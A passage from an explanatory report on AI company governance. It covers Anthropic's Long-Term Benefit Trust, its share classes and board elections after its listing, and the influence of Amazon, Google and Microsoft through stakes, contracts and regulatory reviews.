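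On October 26, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file before selling shares to the public, described the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That wording would be accurate whether or not the seat was still vacant, so it doesn't show whether the Trust had filled it by then.

### Could stockholders override the Trust?

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a more basic concern than empty seats. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had itself disclosed that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but had not disclosed how large those supermajorities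 had to be.

Under the charter that AI Lab Watch later obtained, stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights in two ways. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

| Way of approving a change | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All votes counted together | 75% | 85% |
| Three groups, each of which must approve: | | |
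| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Preferred stock from the first round (Series A) | More than 50% | 50% |
| All other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | 75% |

The threshold did rise from 75% to 85%, as some accounts mention, but only for one of the two methods, and the other could be easier to meet. If the three groups held all the votes, getting each group's approval could have required little more than half of the total before November 2025, and would have required no more than 75% afterwards. The 85% threshold therefore mattered mainly if one of the groups refused.

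Neither the founders nor the investors could easily have used these rules against the other. The group-by-group method needed the founders' approval, and the founders could also block the other method if they held more than 15% of the votes. But the founders needed most of the investors to agree. The early investors, including Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, also had a separate say. Amazon and Google, the largest outside investors, held non-voting shares, which the charter excluded from both calculations.

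The thresholds offered less protection if founders and investors agreed with each other. For example, a rival's progress could convince both groups that the company could no longer be as cautious as the Trust wanted. The Trust was meant to withstand this kind of commercial pressure.

A change to the charter's provisions on the Trust also needed the votes of at least 75% of the board. Once the Trust's directors held three of five seats, or four of seven, no such change could pass without some of them. But in June 2024 the board had four directors, and the Trust had elected only one of them, Kreps. The other three could have met the requirement without him if the charter meant 75% of the directors in office, but not if it meant 75% of the five seats. After Hastings filled the fifth seat in May 2025, three votes were too few on either reading.

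It is less clear whether stockholders who met all these requirements could take away the Trust's rights. AI Lab Watch noticed that another part of the charter seemed to make those rights permanent unless the Trust agreed to convert its shares, but thought this reading "seems crazy". Loops reached a similar conclusion about the September 2026 version, which had no provision letting other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes.

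Delaware's separate class vote on charter amendments supports them on this point, since the Trust was the only holder of Class T. But Anthropic and its lawyers both described a way to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Both accounts can be true if the override works through the trust agreement, which might, for example, oblige the trustees to consent once enough stockholders had voted for a change, or let the stockholders rewrite the Trust's own rules. Loops also thought the mechanism must be in that agreement.

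### The unpublished agreements

Anthropic had not made the trust agreement public when loops wrote in October 2026. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed, and reported that the Trust could block important company decisions. The charter provisions that loops and AI Lab Watch described were more modest, entitling the Trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The notice was meant to let the Trust try to stop those actions through its directors, so it is much less useful when they are not a majority of the directors in office.

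Anthropic also had to give the Trust only five calendar days to act before a sale or transfer of stock with half or more of the voting power. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a threshold of 2%, because a buyer could gain a lot of influence with less than 50%, though it acknowledged not knowing how burdensome such a rule would be.

Morley and colleagues had written that the company and some long-standing stockholders could "enforce" the Trust, and AI Lab Watch feared that this gave them a way to control it. The concern turned out to be smaller than it first seemed. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees misbehave, but a purpose trust has none, so someone else needs the right to hold the trustees to its terms. A later comment by the author on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* said an independent person had described this arrangement as normal in Delaware and relevant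 only if the Trust broke its rules, though the author had not verified this. The same comment tentatively called the voting thresholds "super reasonable".

The charter implied that the Trust was a party to a second document, the voting agreement, and loops pointed out that this might bind the Trust to elect directors in certain ways. Start-ups use voting agreements for that purpose, but also for others, such as requiring every signer to go along with a sale of the company that most holders have approved. There is no evidence that Anthropic's agreement limited the Trust's choice of directors, but nobody outside the company could be sure. If it did, the Trust's four seats would have given it less control over the board than they appeared to.

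Outsiders also struggled to work out who held the votes. The AI Lab Watch post describes an attempt to deduce this from public information, which failed partly because some shares from the 2023 round carried votes and others did not. Share ownership may not show who casts the votes, either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on the exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement, that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

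Anthropic answered the charge that stockholders could undo the Trust by saying that they should be able to, within limits. When it announced the Trust, it called the structure an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and said that few such designs are right the first time. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but stockholders could override them in case the design failed. The majorities required for an override would rise over time because the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

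That is a reasonable case for an override, but it does not explain why the terms should be secret. As a compromise, AI Lab Watch suggested that someone independent of Anthropic read the trust agreement in confidence and report publicly on any serious problems. Loops wanted Anthropic to publish both agreements at once, before the listing. The new charter for the listing gave the founders and employees, acting together, a different way to overrule the Trust.

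## Anthropic after its listing: the Trust elects most directors and the founders elect the rest

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Until then, investors could elect one of its seven directors, common stockholders two, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust four. The listing gave the seven co-founders the power to fill the investors' seat and the two seats already held by Dario and Daniela Amodei. The Trust kept its four seats. If it fills them all, its directors can outvote the founders' directors on whether to release a model, but the founders decide nearly every stockholder vote.

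### Five classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. Two carry a financial claim on the company, and the other three carry only votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus from two days before trading began, sets out the rights of each class. In the table, "general vote" means any vote that stockholders take together, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose.

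| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing most of the directors | None |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
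| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among the holders of Class N stock. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. Class N stock generally becomes Class A stock and gains a vote when a partner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. These sales spread the remaining 49.9% of the vote over more shares but do not reduce the founders' 50.1%.

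Class E is unusual because it gives employees a vote that is separate from any shares they receive as pay. Rijo reports that they lose this vote if they go to work for a rival. Rijo also found that Anthropic had filed the Trust's and the founders' agreements with its prospectus. AI Lab Watch had complained for years, and loops for weeks, that outsiders could not check the Trust's terms.

### Who elects each director

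The investors' seat became one that Class A and Class F stockholders fill together, which in practice means the founders fill it.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The Trust | The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and a fourth seat that was empty in early October |
| 2 | Common stockholders | Class F and Class A | Dario and Daniela Amodei |
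| 1 | Preferred stockholders | Class F and Class A | Not named in the September draft of the prospectus |

The draft appears in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. Anthropic could have kept Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director, in the last seat, but the founders, not the preferred stockholders, would then have decided her re-election.

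The Trust has the right to fill a majority of the authorised seats, so Anthropic cannot dilute that right simply by enlarging the board. On a board of nine, for example, the Trust would elect at least five directors.

Public stockholders cannot decide who fills any of the seven board seats. They have no vote on the four seats the Trust elects, and for the other three, the single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote against 49.9% for all Class A shares combined. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which stockholders vote.

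The Class A vote decides the result if the founders cannot agree, and it will matter much more if the Class F share ever ends. Delaware law also gives Class A holders a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm their class's rights in particular.

The listing also made it much easier for stockholders to sue over how directors balance profit and mission. To sue, a pension fund or a wealthy person worried about AI safety now needs shares worth only $2 million, rather than 2% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, 2% would have cost about $30 billion. Stockholders who sued would still struggle to win, because the law leaves much to the directors' judgment.

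The change to the seventh seat makes an empty Trust seat more costly. Before the listing, Razavi could side with either the Trust's three directors or the Amodeis, so the Trust's directors had some chance of winning her over. Now the founders choose all three of the other directors. If each side votes together, the Shapley–Shubik index gives these results:

| Board | Trust's directors | Directors elected by the founders |
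|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | 1.00 | 0 |
| One Trust seat empty, ties fail | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One Trust seat empty, chief executive breaks ties | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last case, which applies if Anthropic kept the chief executive's tie-breaking vote after the listing, a single vacancy among the Trust's seats shifts control from the Trust-elected directors to the founder-elected ones. The third founder-elected director might vote independently, but the Trust can no longer leave a seat empty for months and still be sure of its majority.

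### How the founders control 50.1% of the vote

The founders own too little of Anthropic to control it with ordinary shares. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. By the time of the prospectus, each founder held about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of about 1.7 billion, or roughly a tenth of the company. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites two people familiar with the plan, who said the extra votes would help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

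Founders of technology companies more often use shares with ten votes each, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin do at Alphabet. That would have worked poorly for Anthropic's founders because they have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. With a tenth of the company and ten votes per share, they would have had about 53% of the votes. After giving away 80% of those shares, they would have had about 17%, assuming the new owners got one vote per share.

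The Class F share preserves the founders' voting power when Anthropic issues new stock, even though their financial stake is diluted. Its number of votes adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the general vote, or about 1.004 votes for each Class A vote. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share's total rises to about 12.05 billion.

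Founders who vote their Class A shares the same way have more than 50.1% of the vote. They own roughly a tenth of all the stock, including non-voting stock, so they hold at least a tenth of the Class A votes, which adds about five percentage points.

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, whose only members at first are the seven founders. They vote it by majority, so four of them can decide any general vote. The Amodeis need two of the other five to agree. Anthropic therefore depends less on one person than SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, although the seven founders have worked together closely since leaving OpenAI in 2020.

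If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders in effect decide. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour one candidate for the board and 40% favour another, the Class F votes also split 60–40, and the first candidate wins with 60% of the total.

This should seldom happen on a yes-or-no question while the LLC has seven founders, because seven people cannot tie unless someone abstains. It could happen more easily after a founder leaves or in an election with several candidates. The rule also gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences, because outsiders decide if they don't.

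A founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan. But a founder can give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the Class F share, Lichtenberg notes. The remaining 2% would be about 4.8 million shares, worth $336 million even at $70 each, the bottom of the price range in the November prospectus, so the founder would still have a large financial stake in the share price.

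A founder who resigned because Anthropic was behaving recklessly would lose a seventh of the control over the Class F share, and the remaining founders would decide how to vote it. If the board instead dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive without cause, Reuters's list of grounds suggests that he might remain a member of the LLC. The founders could keep re-electing him to the board, and the Trust's directors could not remove him because Delaware directors have no power to remove one another.

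### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Reuters describes the trigger slightly differently, as two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remaining. If successors count towards the minimum, the share could continue after most of the founders have left, and how long it lasts would depend largely on who may become a successor.

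Before it ended, control would become more concentrated as the LLC lost members. If the LLC continues to decide by a majority of its members, directing the Class F share would take four members out of seven, three out of five, or two out of three. With three members left, two people could control 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote.

When the Class F share ends, the Class A stockholders will elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Trust will still be able to elect the majority because its own share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz writes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that the Trust will run it once enough of them have left. The allocation of seats gives some reason to doubt both claims. The Trust can already elect most of the directors. The founders' departure would change who elects the minority and who holds the top executive jobs, but it would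 not give the Trust any more seats.

Public stockholders would fill the three seats over more than one annual meeting. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another copy of a Reuters report, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. With seven directors, the groups would have two, two and three members. If each group included one of the seats that the Class A holders fill, replacing all three directors would take three annual meetings.

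Staggered boards were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have moved to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to stockholders. Anthropic has often warned about authoritarian governments getting powerful AI, which is one reason it might want the defence. While the Trust exists, a staggered board adds little protection, because a buyer of every Class A share could elect only three of the seven directors. It would matter more if the Trust lost its share, because a hostile buyer would then need to win elections at two annual meetings to get a majority.

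Staggering the board could inadvertently make it harder for the Trust to remove directors it elected, which it can generally do now. By default, removing a director from a staggered board requires cause, so if the charter did not preserve the Trust's right, the Trust could have to wait up to three years to replace a director who had stopped taking the mission seriously.

### What the Trust and the founders can do to each other

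The Trust acts through the board and the founders through the stockholder vote, so each can block decisions that need approval from both. Under Delaware law, the board must propose a charter amendment before the stockholders can approve it. The Trust's four directors can refuse to propose one, and the founders can vote down one that the board proposes. A merger also needs both approvals. Neither side can ordinarily sell Anthropic, or convert it into an ordinary company without a public benefit duty, over the other's objection.

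The table shows what each side can do if all seven seats are filled, each side's directors vote together, and decisions need only a simple majority of the board.

| Decision | Trust's four directors | Founders' Class F share |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a model's release | Can decide | No vote |
| Changing the safety policy | Can decide | No vote |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Can decide | No vote |
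| Electing the other three directors | No vote | Can decide |
| Merging with another company | Can block | Can block |
| Amending the charter | Can block | Can block |

The bylaws may be a weak point for the Trust. Delaware law allows stockholders to amend a company's bylaws without the board's agreement, and bylaws can require more than a simple majority of directors for certain decisions, as OpenAI's do for dismissing the chief executive. If a majority of the general vote could change Anthropic's bylaws, the founders could require five of the seven directors to agree before the board dismissed Dario Amodei, and the four directors elected by the Trust could no longer dismiss him on their own.

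A charter can block this route by requiring a larger majority or the Trust's consent. Listed companies often require two-thirds of the votes for stockholders to change the bylaws. Under a two-thirds rule, the founders would need about a third of the Class A votes, some of which they already hold, on top of the Class F share.

The founders also have influence over the board that does not depend on the number of seats. Dario Amodei runs the company, and Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs its board. Because the Trust, an independent body, can elect most of the directors, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL. Hastings, whom the Trust elected, is the lead independent director, who usually leads the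 outside directors when the chair is an executive.

### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

In a summary of the prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. If that is right, the Trust is a weaker check than its four seats suggest, because the people it is supposed to oversee can overrule it.

The founders could not remove the Trust's directors with an ordinary vote, because the Class F share has no say in electing or removing them. They also could not abolish the Class T share by amending the charter on their own. The board, where the Trust's directors have a majority, would first have to propose the amendment, and Delaware law would then give the Trust a separate vote as the only holder of Class T stock. The employees' support would not change either requirement.

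Mowshowitz's claim is therefore true only if the charter or the Trust's own agreement contains a special override. There are good reasons to think Anthropic would include one. It has always argued that stockholders should be able to correct the Trust if the design fails, and before the listing, large enough majorities of them could do so without the trustees' consent. Anthropic also described the Trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove most directors, which leaves room for exceptions.

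The employees' special class of stock supports the same conclusion. The founders can already win an ordinary vote without the employees, so a separate class makes sense if some decisions need the employees' agreement as well as the founders'. Overruling the Trust is an obvious candidate, although the prospectus's cover refers only to "certain limited matters".

On this reading, outside investors have lost much of their influence over the Trust's future. Before the listing, they could often block changes to the Trust. If founders and employees can now act alone, investors can neither protect the Trust nor help remove it.

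How much the change weakens the Trust depends on the employees. Many of them joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and they might refuse to help the founders remove directors who had stopped a dangerous release. Some of them would have tested the model, so they would be well placed to judge the danger. If a large majority of employees had to agree, a determined minority could protect the Trust.

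But employees also work for the executives whom the Trust's directors supervise, and many hold stock that would lose value if Anthropic withheld a profitable model. In 2023, more than 90% of OpenAI's staff demanded the resignation of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman. The staff had no vote, so they had to threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff would not need to make that threat, because they could help the founders overrule the Trust by legal means.

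Employees lose their Class E stock when they join a rival, which could skew such a vote. Someone who left for another AI developer because they no longer trusted Anthropic's leaders would lose their vote, while colleagues who still trusted those leaders would keep theirs. But the rule also stops a competitor from gaining influence over the Trust by hiring people who hold the stock, which seems reasonable to prevent.

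An override would probably take longer than an urgent board decision. If the Trust's directors halted a release, the founders would have to organise a vote of thousands of employees before they could use an override to reverse it. The threat of an override might matter more over months, if the Trust had to decide whether to keep supporting directors whom both the founders and the staff opposed.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust loses its share. It told investors it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But the public benefit duty gives directors wide discretion, so the new holder could choose people who interpreted it very differently.

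### Who can stop a dangerous model

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that the company's own tests suggest could help criminals attack power grids. To stop the release, the trustees would have to work through the directors they elect, because they do not manage the company and the Class T share gives them no vote on the decision.

Anthropic's executives can release a model and the board can overrule them, unless the charter, bylaws or board has assigned the decision elsewhere. The four directors elected by the Trust have enough votes to order a halt to the release. They could also dismiss a chief executive who ignored the order, unless that required a special majority. If these directors refused to act, the trustees could replace them.

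Early warning matters because each step takes time. Before the listing, the trustees received Anthropic's safety reports on new models ahead of release, and the charter in force in October 2026 entitled them to notice before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model. Neither the reports nor the notice let the trustees block anything themselves, but both gave them a chance to contact their directors.

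The Class F share makes the Trust's right to notice of large stock transfers much less useful. A buyer could acquire every Class A share and still have only 49.9% of the general vote, just below the charter's notice threshold of half. This strengthens AI Lab Watch's case for a much lower threshold, although securities filings also reveal large purchases of a listed company's stock.

The board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he has experience developing valuable products that could hurt people and waiting for approval before selling them. But neither is an AI researcher, and they will depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to explain the results of safety tests.

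A board committee has only the powers that the board or the company's governing documents give it. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's committee belongs to the company's own board, which could abolish it. But the directors the Trust elects can prevent that as long as they hold a majority on the board.

The board also controls changes to Anthropic's safety policy. It can tighten the policy, loosen it or leave changes to the executives. Stockholders do not ordinarily vote on company policy, so the founders cannot use the Class F share to rewrite the safety policy. Anthropic consulted the trustees on past changes, but they have no veto, so they would again need the directors they elected to stop a change they opposed.

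These powers have not yet been tested publicly. For safety reasons, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. It also chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Both decisions show some willingness to give up revenue, but nothing suggests that the Trust's directors had to impose either on reluctant executives.

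A harder case would involve research that Anthropic considers essential to its business. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, repeatedly, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the Trust's directors concluded that this work was becoming too dangerous, they would have to oppose the chief executive and abandon the strategy that stockholders had invested in to stop it. The law would allow them to do that if their judgment was reasonable and disinterested. It is less certain that four people who mostly have backgrounds in business would be willing to do it.

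### Reactions to the structure

Anthropic defends the arrangement by arguing that its founders and the Trust have different strengths. In the prospectus, it described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". When it appointed Ben Bernanke as a trustee, Anthropic (2026) called the Trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and stressed that trustees are independent of management and investors and own no stock. The company also warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, and reduce the value of their shares.

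Neela Hummel, a financial planner who runs a wealth management firm, welcomed "the separation of two roles we usually conflate: economics and stewardship" (How Is Incorruptible Going?, *Neela Hummel on Anthropic*, 2026). On this view, people who buy shares for their retirement have no particular expertise in supervising powerful AI, and an independent body can do it better. This is a good argument for the Trust but a weaker one for the Class F share, because the founders are executives with large financial stakes in the company.

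Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, with little success. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

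These figures do not show that unequal votes improve performance. Investors are so keen to buy shares in the most promising companies that the founders can demand more control, so strong prospects could easily lead to unequal votes rather than result from them. Investors can also learn little from the comparison about a company where an outside trust elects most of the board.

Critics of founder control worry about what happens when the people in charge are wrong. Ya Libnan points to Meta, which resisted shareholder activists' proposals on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Meta's stockholders had spotted a problem that management preferred not to discuss. Anthropic's outside stockholders could raise a similar concern, but the company would not have to act unless the founders or the Trust's directors agreed.

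*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick profits, but leaves a small group to decide how safe Claude should be and what people may use it for. It adds that customers gain little influence over those choices by buying shares or paying for a subscription.

Jesse Fried, who with Reiter has criticised OpenAI's structure, told Fortune (2026) that the mission directors at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's could do great damage to its owner and "couldn't easily be removed". Anthropic's public stockholders similarly cannot remove the Trust's directors. Anthropic's founders may be able to override the Trust if employees support them. This override makes the Trust less reliable as a safety check, but it could reassure investors who fear that the Trust will go too far.

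Frazier (2026) described the new structure as an "experiment in corporate governance" in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast episode with Roberto Tallarita. Anthropic had called the Trust an experiment in 2023. Kahn expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure.

Much of that pressure can come by means other than votes. Employees who own stock can see its price every day, and a sharp fall could make them harder to keep. Anthropic will also need much more money. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand. Revenue may cover much of the difference, but if Anthropic has to raise the rest, investors can refuse or ask for something in return.

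## Amazon, Google and Microsoft: large investors without board seats

Amazon and Google own more of Anthropic than any other outside investors, and Microsoft had the largest stake in OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025. None of the three elects a director at the developer it funds. All three rent computing power to these developers and compete with them by building their own AI models. Their Shapley–Shubik index is zero on both boards, because the index measures only voting power. Their influence comes from money, information and contracts that the developers cannot easily leave.

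### Why they have no seats

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Both stakes are entirely Class N stock, which has no general vote. Google, Microsoft and five chip companies bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the listing.

Amazon and Google lose little by having no vote while the founders control 50.1% of the general vote. If every Class N share voted like a Class A share, the two companies would have about 28% of the other 49.9%, or 14% of the total, and still could not elect a director. Having no vote would matter much more if the founders' special share ended.

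At OpenAI, Microsoft has no say in choosing directors because the Foundation appoints them all.

Competition law gives large technology companies a reason to stay off these boards. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law, generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. American regulators say a company cannot avoid the rule by sending a different person to each board. A board seat also makes it easier for a regulator to treat an investment as a merger.

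The developers have their own reason to refuse these investors board seats, since a rival's director would hear their plans. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, studied internal documents from the three investors and the two developers. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), quotes a cloud company's remark that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

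Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest.

### Microsoft's observer at OpenAI

Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board after Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. On December 8, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority invited comments on whether the partnership amounted to a merger, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the companies to hand over information in January 2024.

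Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024 to stave off antitrust scrutiny, Reuters reported. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would continue to share information with Microsoft and that stakeholders would meet regularly to discuss the mission, safety and security, so Microsoft kept much of the information that the seat had provided.

Microsoft mainly lost the chance to hear the directors' discussions before they made a decision. Even that might not have warned it of another sudden dismissal. In 2023, four directors signed a document to end Altman's employment, and an observer entitled only to attend meetings may learn nothing about a decision made in writing.

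### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft's contractual rights have been worth more to it than the observer seat. Microsoft and OpenAI made a new agreement as part of the October 2025 restructuring and revised it in April 2026. Several of the October terms depended on when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The table compares the terms announced in Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026).

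| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Runs to 2032, exclusive until AGI | Runs to 2032, not exclusive |
| Selling access to models for use in other companies' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Through any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until a panel of experts verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |
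| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI from its revenue | Not mentioned | Ended |

In October, OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI's new products still generally have to launch first on Azure.

Under the October terms, a declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it. The panel kept OpenAI from deciding alone whether it had achieved AGI. The April revision made the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, so a declaration would now affect much less money.

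The licence gives Microsoft some protection if OpenAI's leadership changes or the company fails. During the 2023 crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." The October agreement covers model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) and, for a limited time, research methods and models that OpenAI intends only for internal use. It requires "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI. The announcement leaves open whether Microsoft could offer a model whose release the Foundation's safety committee had halted.

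Despite its large stake and years of exclusivity, Microsoft could not stop OpenAI from turning to a competitor. In February 2026, Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud, according to the news site Index.vn. The next month, Microsoft reportedly considered legal action over the deal, according to Windows Central. In the April revision that followed, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights but no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI, and it kept its 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Microsoft's contract had therefore given it some bargaining power.

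### How Anthropic's suppliers finance it

Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $121.3 billion of computing from Google, $110.0 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft. It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver. It can end each contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026).

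Some suppliers also provide money in stages. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion paid immediately and the rest depending on milestones. Fortune (2026) reported that a contract caps Google's stake at 15%. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depended on how much computing capacity Anthropic took. Anthropic removed the actual targets from the contracts it published.

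By the listing, Google had $20 billion of its conditional commitment left to invest. It then bought about $10 billion of stock in the private sale, which counted towards that commitment and left $10 billion. The chip designer AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and paid half of that at the listing.

Broadcom, another chip company, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to lend up to $42 billion to cover the rent. Anthropic receives no cash from these loans, because each one replaces a rent payment. The loans normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. The rate is 13% for loans made during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of stock at the listing.

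These arrangements give suppliers a more direct interest in Anthropic's growth than ordinary shareholders have. If the directors delayed a model and revenue fell short of a target, Google might be able to withhold money even though it had no vote on the delay.

### What the British regulator found

The CMA can review a partnership as a merger only if it gives one business enough control over another. British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is *material influence*, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy significantly without being able to dictate it. The next is *de facto* control, where an investor decides that policy in practice despite lacking a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, usually more than half the votes. Reaching any of these levels can count as a merger if the businesses also meet size tests in Britain.

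An investor can have material influence without a board seat, because the CMA can also consider the size of the shareholding, agreements between the companies, and whether one depends on the other for money or supplies. The CMA examined all three partnerships and decided, for different reasons, that none qualified for a merger investigation.

| Partnership | Decision | Did the CMA find material influence? | Why the partnership did not qualify |
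|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | It did not need to decide | The companies did not meet the size tests |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes | Microsoft's influence had not risen to de facto control |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI even though it found that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence", according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Because Microsoft already had material influence, only a further increase would have counted as a new merger. The CMA looked at Microsoft's investment, its role in OpenAI's governance and its supply of computing, and concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, according to Digital Policy Alert's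 *Competition and Markets Authority closed investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI partnership*.

Suggestions that Microsoft had helped Altman return were part of the background to the 15-month inquiry. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that important parts of the partnership changed during it. Joel Bamford, an executive director at the CMA, said the regulator had taken recent changes into account. He also warned that the decision concerned only the CMA's jurisdiction and did not give the partnership a clean bill of health, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

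Critics suspected that political pressure to promote economic growth had affected the outcome. Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called the decision a sign that those companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The timing may have added to the suspicion, since the CMA announced its decision the day after it formally opened the inquiry, although it had been gathering evidence since 2023.

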